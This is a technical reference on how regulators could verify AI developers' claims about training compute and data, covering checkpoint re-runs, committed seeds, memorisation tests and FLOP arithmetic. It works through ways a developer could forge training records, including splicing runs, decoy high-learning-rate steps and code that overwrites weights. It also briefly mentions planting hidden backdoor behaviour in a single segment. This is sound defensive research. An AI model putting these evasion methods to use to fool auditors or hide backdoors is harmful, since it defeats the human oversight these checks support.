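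Fixing the dataset and its order makes it harder to add undeclared data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) considers a developer that trained on forbidden data and would rather report a different dataset. Its goal is a test that a developer can pass only by reporting the true one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a developer that trains on α times as much data as it committed to. A share 1 − 1/α of its steps must use uncommitted examples, so Q random checks of a step's input find at least one of them with probability 1 − α^(−Q). If the developer used twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of catching it. If it used 10% more, the same chance requires 49 checks.

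**Initial weights.** A developer could train a model for months, start the record halfway through, and present the weights at that point as the random starting weights. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights produced by a public random number generator from a short seed. The verifier feeds the seed into the generator and compares the output with the first checkpoint. The seed must be short so that a developer can't find one that produces trained weights. A 64-bit seed allows about 2 × 10^19 starting points, far fewer than the possible settings of even a small network, so the chance that one of them resembles a trained model is negligible.

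Without a committed seed, the verifier has to rely on the statistical test in Proof-of-Learning, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual and claimed distributions of a layer's initial weights. The test is sensitive enough that at least one layer of ResNet-20 failed after seven training steps on average, and ResNet-50 failed after a single step, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. Jia and colleagues also tried to run 50 steps of training backwards to reach a plausible starting point, and the result failed too. But the test ignores which weight has which value. Someone could draw random values from the claimed distribution and assign them to the trained weights in rank order, which would pass the test and might preserve some of the training. A committed seed prevents this because it fixes the initial value of each weight.

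*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) computes the seed from the developer's identity and earlier blocks on a public ledger, so the developer can't choose it. This is meant to stop people from submitting a copy of someone else's run. It also means that the recorded run can't have begun before those blocks existed.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers to practice tasks, so the training data depends on weights that don't exist when the run starts. Shavit saw no obvious way to commit to such data in advance, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still list this as an open problem. They sketch a solution in which the developer commits to the method of producing the data by fixing the random seeds, the settings for generating answers and the rule for scoring them. A recorded checkpoint and a seed then determine the answers, so a verifier can regenerate them.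 If another trained model does the scoring, that model needs its own training record, so they suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a program can score.

This would not cover everything, because a verifier can't regenerate the ratings of human judges or the replies of a website that the model visited during training. The developer can still fix such material before the draw by hashing it as it arrives, but by then the developer knows how the run is going. The same is true when engineers change the settings during a run. Anthropic's December statement seems to include reinforcement learning, so checking a claim like that would have the same limits.

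### How many segments to check

Suppose a share φ of the segments in a committed record is false, meaning that a re-run wouldn't reproduce them. A segment drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − φ. All of k independent draws land on genuine segments with probability (1 − φ)^k, so the verifier finds at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − φ)^k.

For a 95% chance, (1 − φ)^k has to be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − φ). With φ = 1% this is 298.1, so the verifier needs 299 segments. With φ = 50% it needs five.

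| Share of segments that are false | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small φ, the verifier needs to check about 3/φ segments for a 95% chance of catching a false one. The exact number is slightly lower because the verifier won't draw the same segment twice. If 10 segments out of 1,000 are false, checking 258 is enough, instead of about 300.

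The number of segments hardly affects how many must be drawn, but it does affect how much compute is needed to re-run them. Re-running 299 segments out of 1,000 would take 30% of the original compute, which no regulator could afford for a frontier model. With 10,000 shorter segments, re-running 299 would take only 3%, but the developer would need ten times as many checkpoints.

More draws also give an honest developer more chances to fail. At the worst failure rate that Su and colleagues measured for honest segments, 1.1%, an honest developer would have a 96% chance of failing at least one of 299 re-runs. Exactly repeatable training doesn't remove the problem, because chips occasionally make unnoticed errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or between 100 and 1,000 errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model.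 In a record of 1,000 segments, even 100 errors would spoil nearly one segment in ten.

They consider it an open question how to tell such faults from deliberate changes, since a cheat could disguise a deliberate change as a fault. Searching for the step where two records first differ would probably help. An isolated chip error affects one step, and the training after it should be reproducible from the weights recorded after the error. Thousands of hidden steps wouldn't produce that pattern. A verifier that intends to make hundreds of draws should plan for some of these searches.

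### How much work one false segment can hide

The formula accounts for how many segments are false but not for how much computation each one hides. Suppose the developer from earlier, which spends 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 0.9 × 10^25 to stay below the EU threshold, cuts one long stretch out of the record and presents the checkpoints on either side as consecutive. If the record has 1,000 segments, φ is 0.1%, yet the one false segment hides 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Re-running 29 random segments has a 2.9% chance of finding it.

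A clock can limit this. The derivation that follows is original to this reference, and nobody has tried it in an audit. Suppose the developer publishes a commitment to each checkpoint as soon as it exists, and a regulator or a public ledger records the time. Chips can't exceed their peak speed, so

work inside a segment ≤ number of chips × peak speed × time between the two commitments.

Suppose the developer has 25,000 H100s, each running at half its peak of about 10^15 operations a second. The reported 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would take 8.3 days, or 12 minutes per segment. The missing 6 × 10^24 FLOP would take at least 2.8 days even at full speed. The time-stamps would therefore show one segment lasting almost three days among hundreds that lasted 12 minutes, and the verifier would choose to re-run that one instead of relying on random sampling to pick it.

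The developer could instead spread the hidden work over many segments and keep to the normal pace. With the chips reportedly at half speed, a 12-minute segment has room for at most another 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Hiding 6 × 10^24 FLOP that way takes at least 667 false segments, and three random draws then find one with a probability of 96%. In general, if the hidden work is r times the reported work, and the reported work uses a share u of the chips' peak capacity, then

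φ ≥ r × u / (1 − u).

Here r is 2/3 and u is 1/2, which gives φ ≥ 2/3. A developer can lower this bound by claiming that its chips ran slowly. If it reports 30% of peak speed, φ can be as low as 29%, and the verifier needs nine draws for a 95% chance. The verifier should time its own re-runs to check whether that speed is plausible.

The bound holds only if the peak speed used is that of the chips' fastest supported number format and the verifier knows how many chips there are, which requires inspecting them. Each checkpoint must also be new when its hash is published, but a time-stamp shows only that the checkpoint existed by then. A developer could finish the whole run in secret and then publish a hash every 12 minutes. To prevent this, the verifier could issue a fresh random number after each commitment and require the developer to use it to shuffle the data for the next segment. The ledger-based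 seed in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* serves the same purpose for the start of the run.

Even then, a developer could train a second model without recording it and copy its weights into a false segment of the record. Timing wouldn't reveal this, because copying takes almost no time, but a sudden jump in the weights might.

### Random draws or the largest changes

Jia and colleagues look for such jumps. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, their verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs the training steps behind the Q largest moves. Honest updates tend to be small, while someone who fakes a record with little computation usually has to make a large move somewhere.

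In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) tested the rule of checking the largest changes against a thief who has a finished model but no training record. The thief trains the stolen model a little further to get a genuine record of the ending, trains another model briefly from a random start to get a genuine beginning, and joins the two. Only the step that joins them is false. The change at that step was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and far larger than any honest update, so checking the single largest change in each of the 200 epochs was enough to find it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. On this evidence, they recommend checking the largest one or two changes per epoch.

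Jia and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this rule. A cheat who knows Q can train for Q steps in every epoch at a very high learning rate. Those steps are genuine and produce the largest changes, so the verifier uses all its re-runs on them. They suggest raising Q, adding some random checks, or occasionally testing the model's performance, which such steps would probably damage.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to the compute behind it when checking for an under-claim. Training for a long time at a low learning rate can change the weights less than training briefly at a high one. Large language models may train on much of their text only once, so a verifier would have to apply the rule to fixed blocks of segments instead of epochs.

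A verifier loses little by combining random checks with targeted ones. Suppose it can re-run 30 of 1,000 segments. If it picks all 30 at random, it has a 96% chance of catching a developer with 100 false segments, but only a 3% chance of catching one with a single false segment. If it instead picks ten by looking for the largest changes and the longest time gaps, and the other 20 at random, its chance of catching the developer with 100 false segments drops to about 88%. But it will almost certainly check a lone splice or a three-day gap, unless the developer has planted decoys. Random picks should make up the larger share because their odds hold even if the developer knows the selection rule.

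Shavit sees an advantage in keeping some tests secret. Because the developer has to commit to its record without knowing how the verifier will examine it, a verifier can build up a private collection of checks, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. This should deter a cautious developer from cheating. But a secret test is hard to defend in public if the developer disputes the result, whereas anyone can recompute a random draw.

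### SciCheck: commitments every epoch

*SciCheck*, from November 2026, combines most of these pieces and compares the detection formula with experiments. A scientist experiments freely, then posts a "blueprint" with the dataset, architecture and settings of one run before training under it. The scientist records the run in segments of 50 steps, saving for each segment the weights and optimizer state at the start, the list of batches, and the weights at the end.

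At the end of every epoch, the scientist puts that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root to a ledger. Randomness that appears only afterwards, such as the next block's hash, determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments selected so far. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but nobody can examine the deleted segments later, even if a new reason for suspicion turns up.

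The verifier re-runs each selected segment and divides the error by how far the weights moved during it. It sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in re-runs of its own honest training. A separate statistical test compares the gradients the scientist reports with those from the verifier's run.

The experiments used three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights: one that classifies particle-physics data, one that tells cats from dogs, and one that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. The verifier checked ten segments per run. Some dishonest scientists reversed the sign of part of the gradient, and others trained on corrupted examples. *SciCheck* rejected all of these runs, because the tampering affected every segment.

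The remaining cheats skipped the last part of training and repeated their last genuine checkpoint to fill the record. These runs test the formula directly:

| Share of the run skipped | Forged runs that should pass, by the formula | Forged runs that passed the re-run check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | none |

The worst result came from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of the 45 runs with 10% skipped went undetected. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a false segment. The exact odds of this are 30%, but it happened in 47% of runs, a large gap for 45 runs that could still be bad luck. In the other undetected run, a draw hit the segment in which training had stopped, where 35 of the 50 steps were genuine. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was within that network's tolerance of 0.65. The formula assumes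 that a re-run always detects a false segment, but a loose tolerance can let one pass.

The cat-and-dog network also accounted for all the honest runs that *SciCheck* rejected, 4.4% of that network's total. Its calculations don't repeat exactly on graphics chips, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a recorded segment can be wrong by most of the distance the weights moved and still pass.

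The statistical test added almost nothing to these results, and it requires the verifier to do a full training run. That makes the whole procedure take 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model. Re-running ten segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission, so it is the only part a verifier could consider for a large model.

The guarantee depends on committing to a ledger and taking the draws from it, but the experiments did neither and made all the draws at the start of each run. This made no difference in the tests, because none of the cheats looked at the draws. A cheat who did look could exploit the epoch-by-epoch design. If the verifier has announced ten checks in total and the tenth comes up in epoch 18, the scientist knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs and can invent them. *SciCheck* suggests checking every segment independently with the same small probability,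 so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues handle the same problem with a separate secret seed for each window of training. The verifier commits to the seed before the window begins and reveals it only after the developer has frozen that part of the record.

A scientist who tampers with a single segment, for example to plant a hidden behaviour, would usually go undetected, because ten draws had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of hitting it. The forgers in these experiments also used one crude strategy, and none built checkpoints designed to survive a re-run, although other researchers had already done so against Proof-of-Learning.

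## Keeping the training data, or a sample of it

To re-run each randomly drawn segment, the verifier needs the training data as well as the checkpoints, because the model has to receive the same tokens in the same order as in the original run. Changing one token slightly changes the gradient. Swapping two batches changes both gradients, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

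Storing the right documents isn't enough, because training code joins documents and then cuts the combined text into pieces. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues joined the documents into one stream, with a separator token after each, and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens. If an early document lost a single token, every later window would start and end one token further along in the text.

The batches also depend on the number of chips, because ordinary data-loading code shuffles and divides the data separately for each chip. A run on 48 chips therefore produces different batches from a run on one. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the stream before dividing it among chips. With R chips, chip r takes window m whenever m divided by R leaves remainder r, so a verifier with one machine can work through the same windows in sequence. Their saved files also record the position in the stream: how many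 documents the run has taken from each source, the state of the random generator that picks the next source, and the leftover tokens of an unfinished window. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) save a similar position marker in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning. They warn that without it a re-run can take a different path even if the weights look plausible.

### Keeping every token

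Storing the whole token sequence gives the verifier the most freedom. The verifier can re-run any segment, search the text for forbidden material, and apply new tests years later. Open-1B's public dataset contains about 450 billion tokens from 332 million documents, and the training run used 400 billion of those tokens.

Commercial developers resist keeping such an archive because it would preserve copyrighted works and personal data that could lead to lawsuits, and because thieves could copy it. Shavit's proposed closed cluster would limit the exposure, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call shared infrastructure of that kind "a tall order" for rival states.

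Privacy law can also force a developer to delete parts of the archive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data that the law requires the holder to keep. That exception might cover training records kept under a statutory duty, but it would not cover a voluntary archive.

Deleting a small share of the documents would make many exact re-runs fail. Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides its training into about 810 segments of about 364,000 documents each. If its developer had to erase one document in a million, chosen at random, about 30% of the segments would lose at least one. If it had to erase one in 100,000, 97% would. Overwriting each erased document with the same number of blank tokens would keep the later windows in place, but the segment would still fail an exact comparison. It might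 pass a comparison that allows some tolerance, because an average document makes up only about three millionths of a segment's tokens. None of the experiments described so far tested this.

Deletions also conflict with the rule from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues that a missing file counts as a failure. If applied strictly, it would fail honest developers who had obeyed an erasure request. Developers would have to log each deletion before the draw, so that they couldn't delete the selected files and claim that someone had requested their erasure.

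### Keeping hashes of everything and a sample in full

A developer can instead hash every document and every batch, publish the Merkle root, and keep only a random sample of the text. The hashes fix which documents the developer claims to have used and in what order. If a publisher later provides a file, the developer can reveal the secret number it added to each hash so that anyone can check whether the file is among those documents. The file must be identical to the last byte, so a reformatted copy of the same book would not match.

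Hashes don't show that any training took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes pricing training data by how much it improves a model, describes a ledger with an entry for each step or checkpoint. Each entry holds the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's test scores and a commitment to the new weights. An auditor recomputes the dataset's root, follows the chain of hashes, checks the first and last weights, and checks that the scores agree with the entries. The auditor doesn't rerun any training steps, so someone could pass the audit with made-up entries in the middle of the ledger, as long as they were consistent.

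How the developer takes the sample determines what the verifier can do with it. The verifier can re-run complete segments, and *SciCheck* keeps exactly those that the draw selected. Scattered documents don't allow re-runs, because most of each segment's batches are missing, but they do show what the data was like. By the 3/φ rule from the previous section, 3,000 random documents have a 95% chance of including at least one from a category that makes up 0.1% of the dataset. The scattered sample is small, so a verifier would do well to ask for both kinds. Whichever kind the developer keeps, nobody can apply a new test to the deleted text.

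A batch hash shows that the verifier has received the batch that the developer recorded, but not that the batch belongs to the declared dataset. The full *ReplayAudit* design commits to the dataset with a Merkle root to close this gap, although the prototype that Xia and colleagues tested checks only batch hashes and positions. They also treat harmful data as out of scope if the provider has properly committed it, because a re-run reproduces training on harmful text as faithfully as training on any other text.

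### Rebuilding the data from its sources

A developer uses the least storage by keeping only the list of sources, the code that cleans, tokenises and shuffles the text, and the random seed. The verifier can then regenerate the batches it needs, as the protocol of Su and colleagues allows. Open-1B's data stream depends only on a seed and the lists of files in its corpus. This works because its four sources are published datasets that stay the same. A developer that crawled the web itself can't rely on downloading the same text again, since pages change and disappear.

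Code can change the data just as easily. Python's built-in hash function gives different results each time the program starts, so Donaghy and colleagues had to use a fixed hash function to seed the shuffling of each source. Filters carry a similar risk. For one of its sources, Open-1B takes only pages with an educational score of at least 3. If a verifier recomputed these scores on another chip, a page could score 2.9999 instead of 3.0001 and be dropped, which would shift everything after it. Storing the list of selected documents avoids this.

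If the training data is rebuilt incorrectly, the re-run fails just as it would if the developer's record were false. The verifier can tell these cases apart by checking each rebuilt batch against a stored hash of its tokens before training on it. The hashes take little space, so a developer that relies on rebuilding has no good reason to leave them out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on ways to check rules on large-scale AI, suggests that developers also prove where a random sample of their data came from. They could give the sample's position in a large public dataset or ask the supplier to confirm where it came from. Someone could plant material in a public dataset in advance, and the report's simplest remedy is to accept only datasets old enough to make this impractical. The developer's models would then perform somewhat worse.

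### A seed made from the data

A verifier may hold a perfect archive and still not know whether the model trained on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, calls a protocol that settles this a Proof-of-Training-Data. Its first part ties the order of training to the content of the dataset. The developer hashes every example d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit random number r of its own choice, and hashes the result:

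s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Public random generators turn this seed s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. The developer leaves the last few examples in that order out of training, to use as text the model hasn't seen. The number r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A verifier needs only the hashes to recompute s, so it can check the initial weights and the order without reading the text.

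The seed s is meant to stop a developer from finding a second, permitted dataset that leads to the same final weights. Known attacks add noise to the examples or choose their order so that a batch's gradient pushes the weights towards a target. The attacker has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that batch. But changing even one example changes s, which reshuffles the whole dataset and replaces the starting weights, so the attacker has to start again.

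Choi and colleagues also argue that nobody could search for starting weights that happen to lead to the target. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its output unchanged, so training can end at an enormous number of equivalent sets of weights, most of them probably far from the target. They present this argument as informal, and it fails for linear models, which reach the same solution from any start.

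### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

The seed helps only if the developer really trained in that order. To check, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where the loss is the model's prediction error. Suppose that before a segment the model's loss is 3.40 on unseen text and 3.41 on one of the segment's examples. After the segment, the figures are 3.38 and 3.30. Memorisation has risen from −0.01 to 0.08, a jump of 0.09.

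The main experiments trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment of the data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it and then faded. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in the versions of Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of public models whose makers published the exact data order. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low. In the 1-billion version, it was still visible near the end of training even using only 0.1% of the data.

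The protocol uses the jumps partly to check the order of the training data. The verifier finds the median jump at a checkpoint across random training examples, then counts how many examples from the claimed segment exceed it. If the claimed order were false, about half would, and the chance of 560 or more out of 1,000 doing so would be under one in 10,000.

To look for data that the developer claimed to train on but skipped, the verifier finds the cut-off below which the lowest 10% of unseen examples fall. Skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them fall below it too. If the developer skipped a share κ of a segment, at least 0.1κ of the segment's examples should be below the cut-off, so dividing the observed share by 10% gives an upper limit on κ. If 2% of a segment's examples are below the cut-off, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment.

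The verifier also checks that the loss on unseen text falls smoothly and that no weight change stands out from those just before and after it. It re-runs every segment that looks suspicious, plus a few random ones. On a 1% sample of the data, the memorisation tests take about 1.3% of the original training compute, because they need four loss measurements per sampled example and each takes about a third as much compute as a training pass. The same compute would re-run 13 of 1,000 segments, whereas the memorisation tests cover all of them.

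### False records that the test catches and misses

| False record | Does the memorisation test catch it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs spliced together | Yes, the model has no memory of the segments before the splice | An abrupt weight change |
| Checkpoints made by averaging two others | Yes, with 1% of the data | The loss curve can look normal |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's claimed data skipped | Yes, as a rough upper limit | A re-run can confirm it |
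| One segment with 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from computer code | No | A larger weight change, and a re-run |
| A modest amount of extra data in a few segments | No | Only a re-run that happens to hit one |

Choi and colleagues plot these results but don't report detection or false-alarm rates, so a regulator couldn't take an error rate from the plots. The plots cover 20 random seeds for skipped data and four for added data. The upper limit on skipped data isn't strict, and in some tests it was slightly below the true share.

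For an under-claim, the two rows marked "No" matter most. The verifier can't test for text it doesn't have, so a developer that trained on 50% more data than it declared would pass the memorisation test. If the developer spread the extra data over the whole run, a few random re-runs should find it. If it concentrated the data in a few segments, the weights would change more than usual there. Removing an equal amount of declared data would hide that change, but the test for skipped data should then detect the removal. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might instead hide the change by using a lower learning rate than it reports, but they did not test this.

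The test is more useful against invented checkpoints. In *SciCheck*, cheats who repeated their last genuine checkpoint could escape random re-runs. Two identical checkpoints would show no jump in memorisation for any example, so applying the test to every segment should expose this kind of cheating. However, *SciCheck*'s networks are much smaller and are trained on the same data many times, a setting for which Choi and colleagues say the test may need adjusting.

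Later authors have mostly accepted the idea but point out that it has had little testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the random starting weights, random order and memorisation checks as powerful defences, but notes that only limited experiments support them. It also describes an attack that the original doesn't discuss. A developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, and that segment would re-run perfectly. The report suggests requiring code with separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update, so that the verifier can substitute its own gradient calculation. Random order also conflicts with training plans that deliberately present data in a particular order.

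Donaghy and colleagues object that any probabilistic test could miss a backdoor, since a few training examples are enough to plant one. This is a good reason to re-run every step exactly when checking for hidden behaviour, but it matters much less when checking a compute claim, because training on a few examples takes almost no compute.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) raises a more general doubt about tests of memorisation. If a verifier suspects that a developer used an undeclared book and finds that the model predicts it well, the verifier can't tell how often a model that had never trained on the book would do the same, so the rate of false accusations is unknown. The order test largely avoids this problem because the seed assigns examples to segments at random, so the verifier can compare each segment with examples from elsewhere in the same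 run. According to the paper, a similar test is sound if someone inserts one randomly chosen text into the training data and compares the model's response to it with its response to others that might equally have been chosen.

### Logging data that a model writes

In reinforcement learning, the developer can't make a seed from the whole dataset because the model generates its own training data during the run. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover this case, but they describe an extension for data that arrives in large blocks. The developer makes a new seed from each block and uses it to shuffle that block. The blocks have to be large because ten examples, for instance, have only 3.6 million possible orders, and a forger could try them all.

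Regenerating the answers later is difficult. The weights used to generate an answer may have existed for only one step, between two checkpoints, and recovering them means repeating the training up to that step, which requires the earlier answers. Rounding differences between chips can also change the answers. A model chooses each word by comparing a random number with a running total of probabilities. If the random number is 0.62000 and the total is 0.61999 on one chip and 0.62001 on another, the two chips choose different words, and the rest of the two answers will usually differ.

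The developer therefore has to save this data as it appears. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes such a log for reinforcement learning in a simulated environment. For every move it stores the seed that reset the environment, the model's action, the resulting state, the reward and whether the episode ended. For each update of the weights, it stores the step number and hashes of the gradient and of the checkpoints before and after. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. For a language model, an equivalent log would need to hold:

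- the step number of the weights that wrote the answer;
- the task, the sampling settings and the random seed;
- every token that the model wrote, with the probability it gave to that token, which many update rules need;
- every reply from a tool, website or person;
- the score, and the version of the program or model that gave it;
- the training step that used the answer, or a note that none did.

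With this log, the verifier can re-run the weight updates without generating any text. *Auditability Is Not One Property* warns that an intact log that replays correctly doesn't prove that the claimed training produced it. A developer could have a different model write the answers, and the updates would still match. To check for this, the verifier could run a sample of the logged answers through the weights that supposedly generated them, which it recovers during the re-run, and compare the resulting probabilities with the logged ones. This takes less work than generating the text again, and small rounding differences would hardly affect the comparison.

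Text that another model writes for training raises the same problem, even when the developer prepares it before the run. The code that requested the text is of little use once the other model's owner has withdrawn that model. *SKT* (2026), a system in which "teacher" models solve tasks to produce training examples, logs the teacher's identity, the outcome and the checkers' verdicts for each attempt, but discards the text of rejected attempts. The verifier can therefore count the failures, but the fields that *SKT* lists don't include an attempt's length. Estimating the compute used to generate the discarded text would require at least a token count for every attempt, which the developer has to record before deleting the text.

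## What the files show about parameters, tokens and steps

A verifier who trusts the checkpoints and the data still has to turn them into a number of FLOP. The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The number of tokens is the batch size, in tokens, times the number of steps. A developer who underreports compute therefore has to understate the model size, the batch size or the number of steps, unless the unreported compute falls outside the formula.

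### Where the 6 comes from

Two of the scientists behind Anthropic's December statement helped establish this estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to compare models of very different sizes.

Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by one number per token and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. The backward pass takes about four: a multiplication and an addition to pass the error back to the previous layer, and the same again to compute the weight's gradient from the error and the layer's input. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a paper on language models that read raw bytes, gives the same total of six operations per parameter.

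The formula leaves out the weight update. In the two-weight example, 10 of the 26 operations updated the running averages and the weights, but that work happens once per step regardless of the number of tokens. With 16 million tokens in a batch, each weight takes part in about 100 million operations before an update that takes roughly a dozen more.

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

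6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta reports the same total, but it probably used the same formula, so the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic. The total is also consistent with the reported hardware. At Meta's figure of 400 trillion operations per second for each of 16,384 H100s, the run would take 67 days, and Meta describes a 54-day period within the run.

The formula also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which use no weights. These take about 6 × width × layers × sequence length FLOP per token, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers. The comparisons add 4% to the estimate with sequences of 8,192 tokens and 67% with sequences of 131,072, so Meta saved long sequences for the last stage, which had about 800 billion tokens. Meta's description suggests that these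 tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. If so, and if every sequence in that stage was 131,072 tokens long, the whole run took about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 13% more than Meta's figure.

Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their weights into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. If it had trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, the formula would give 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all of them. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two.

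### Parameters

The parameter count is the hardest of these quantities to misstate, because a checkpoint stores every weight matrix together with its dimensions. A verifier can add up the sizes without running the model. Meta's published dimensions for Llama 3.1 405B give this count:

| Part of the model | Matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, queries and output | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 | 537 million per layer |
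| Attention, keys and values | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 34 million per layer |
| Feed-forward part | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2,617 million per layer |
| All 126 layers | | 401.6 billion |
| Vocabulary tables, input and output | 2 × 128,000 × 16,384 | 4.2 billion |
| Total | | 405.8 billion |

Researchers disagree about which of these weights to count in the formula. Kaplan and McCandlish's paper excludes both vocabulary tables. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) counts every linear layer, including the output table, and emphasizes that the definition affects its results. For Llama 3.1 405B, the choice changes the total by about 1% at most. In a small model with 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a single table has 39 million weights, compared with 85 million in the layers.

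A single checkpoint also gives a first indication of which weights the developer was training. Most developers use an update rule called Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each weight being trained, both keep running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Frozen weights, which the developer holds fixed, need neither average.

With two checkpoints, the verifier can check which weights were frozen by subtraction, since frozen weights are identical in both. Frozen weights still use compute. Each takes two operations per token in the forward pass, and another two if the error has to pass back through it to reach a layer that is still training. If a developer freezes the first half of a model and counts only the other half, at 6 operations per weight per token, its estimate is 25% too low. If the frozen half lies between trained layers, the estimate can be as much as 40% too low.

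A weight can change between checkpoints even if the model never uses it, because AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Every entry in an unused matrix would shrink by the same factor, about 0.8% over 1,000 steps at Llama 3's highest learning rate, and a verifier could spot that pattern. But the verifier needs a re-run to learn what the code does with each matrix. This matters more when a developer exaggerates its compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such a developer could submit code with pointless calculations that it never ran, and rates this as the hardest form of exaggeration to counter.

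In a mixture-of-experts model, the matrix sizes give the total number of parameters but not the number of experts used per token, which is a setting. If a developer trained with eight experts per token but declared four, a re-run with four would produce different outputs, gradients and weights. Testing a single checkpoint takes less computation and may give a hint, since the model should predict text best with the number of experts it trained with.

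A chip snapshot is much less informative than a checkpoint because it holds only a piece of the model, and an inspector can't tell from it how many other pieces there are, as Shavit notes. The developer has to supply a complete checkpoint that contains the piece.

### Tokens

A checkpoint contains no direct trace of how much text the model has processed. It may include a position in the data stream, but that is only a number the developer's software wrote. The verifier has to calculate the number of tokens from the batch size and the number of steps, and the batch size can change during a run.

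Meta started Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the batch size after 252 million tokens and again after 2.87 trillion. In the last configuration for ordinary sequences, 128 groups of chips each processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which makes 16.8 million tokens per step. On this schedule the run took about 1.1 million steps, roughly 342,000 of them with the middle batch size. A verifier has to add up the tokens separately for each batch size, because multiplying all the steps by the final batch size would give 18.5 trillion tokens, 18% too many.

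The developer can also lower the total by choosing what counts as a training token. The formula needs every token that passes through the model, including repeats. Dataset size undercounts these tokens if the model saw some of the data several times, as happened with parts of the data in Llama 3's later fine-tuning. There, Meta also ignored the model's errors on the prompt and trained it only to predict the response. An average example had 846 tokens, 310 of them in the final response, so counting only those 310 would leave out 63% of the tokens the chips processed.

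Comparing two checkpoints gives little information about the batch size. Kingma and Ba (2014), who introduced the Adam optimizer, point out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves its updates unchanged. A larger batch mostly makes the gradient less noisy and therefore smaller, and Adam largely cancels out that change in size. The weights could therefore move about as far between two checkpoints with 10 million tokens per step as with 7 million.

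The average of the squared gradient keeps the information that Adam cancels. Where noise dominates, this average is inversely proportional to the batch size. A verifier could load one checkpoint, measure the noise on a few thousand sequences and predict the average for the declared batch. If the real batch was 50% larger, the stored average would be up to a third lower than predicted. With sequences as long as Llama 3's, the test would take about as much compute as one or two training steps. None of the experiments described so far included this test. Developers also often cap the size of very large gradients, which would make the result less clear.

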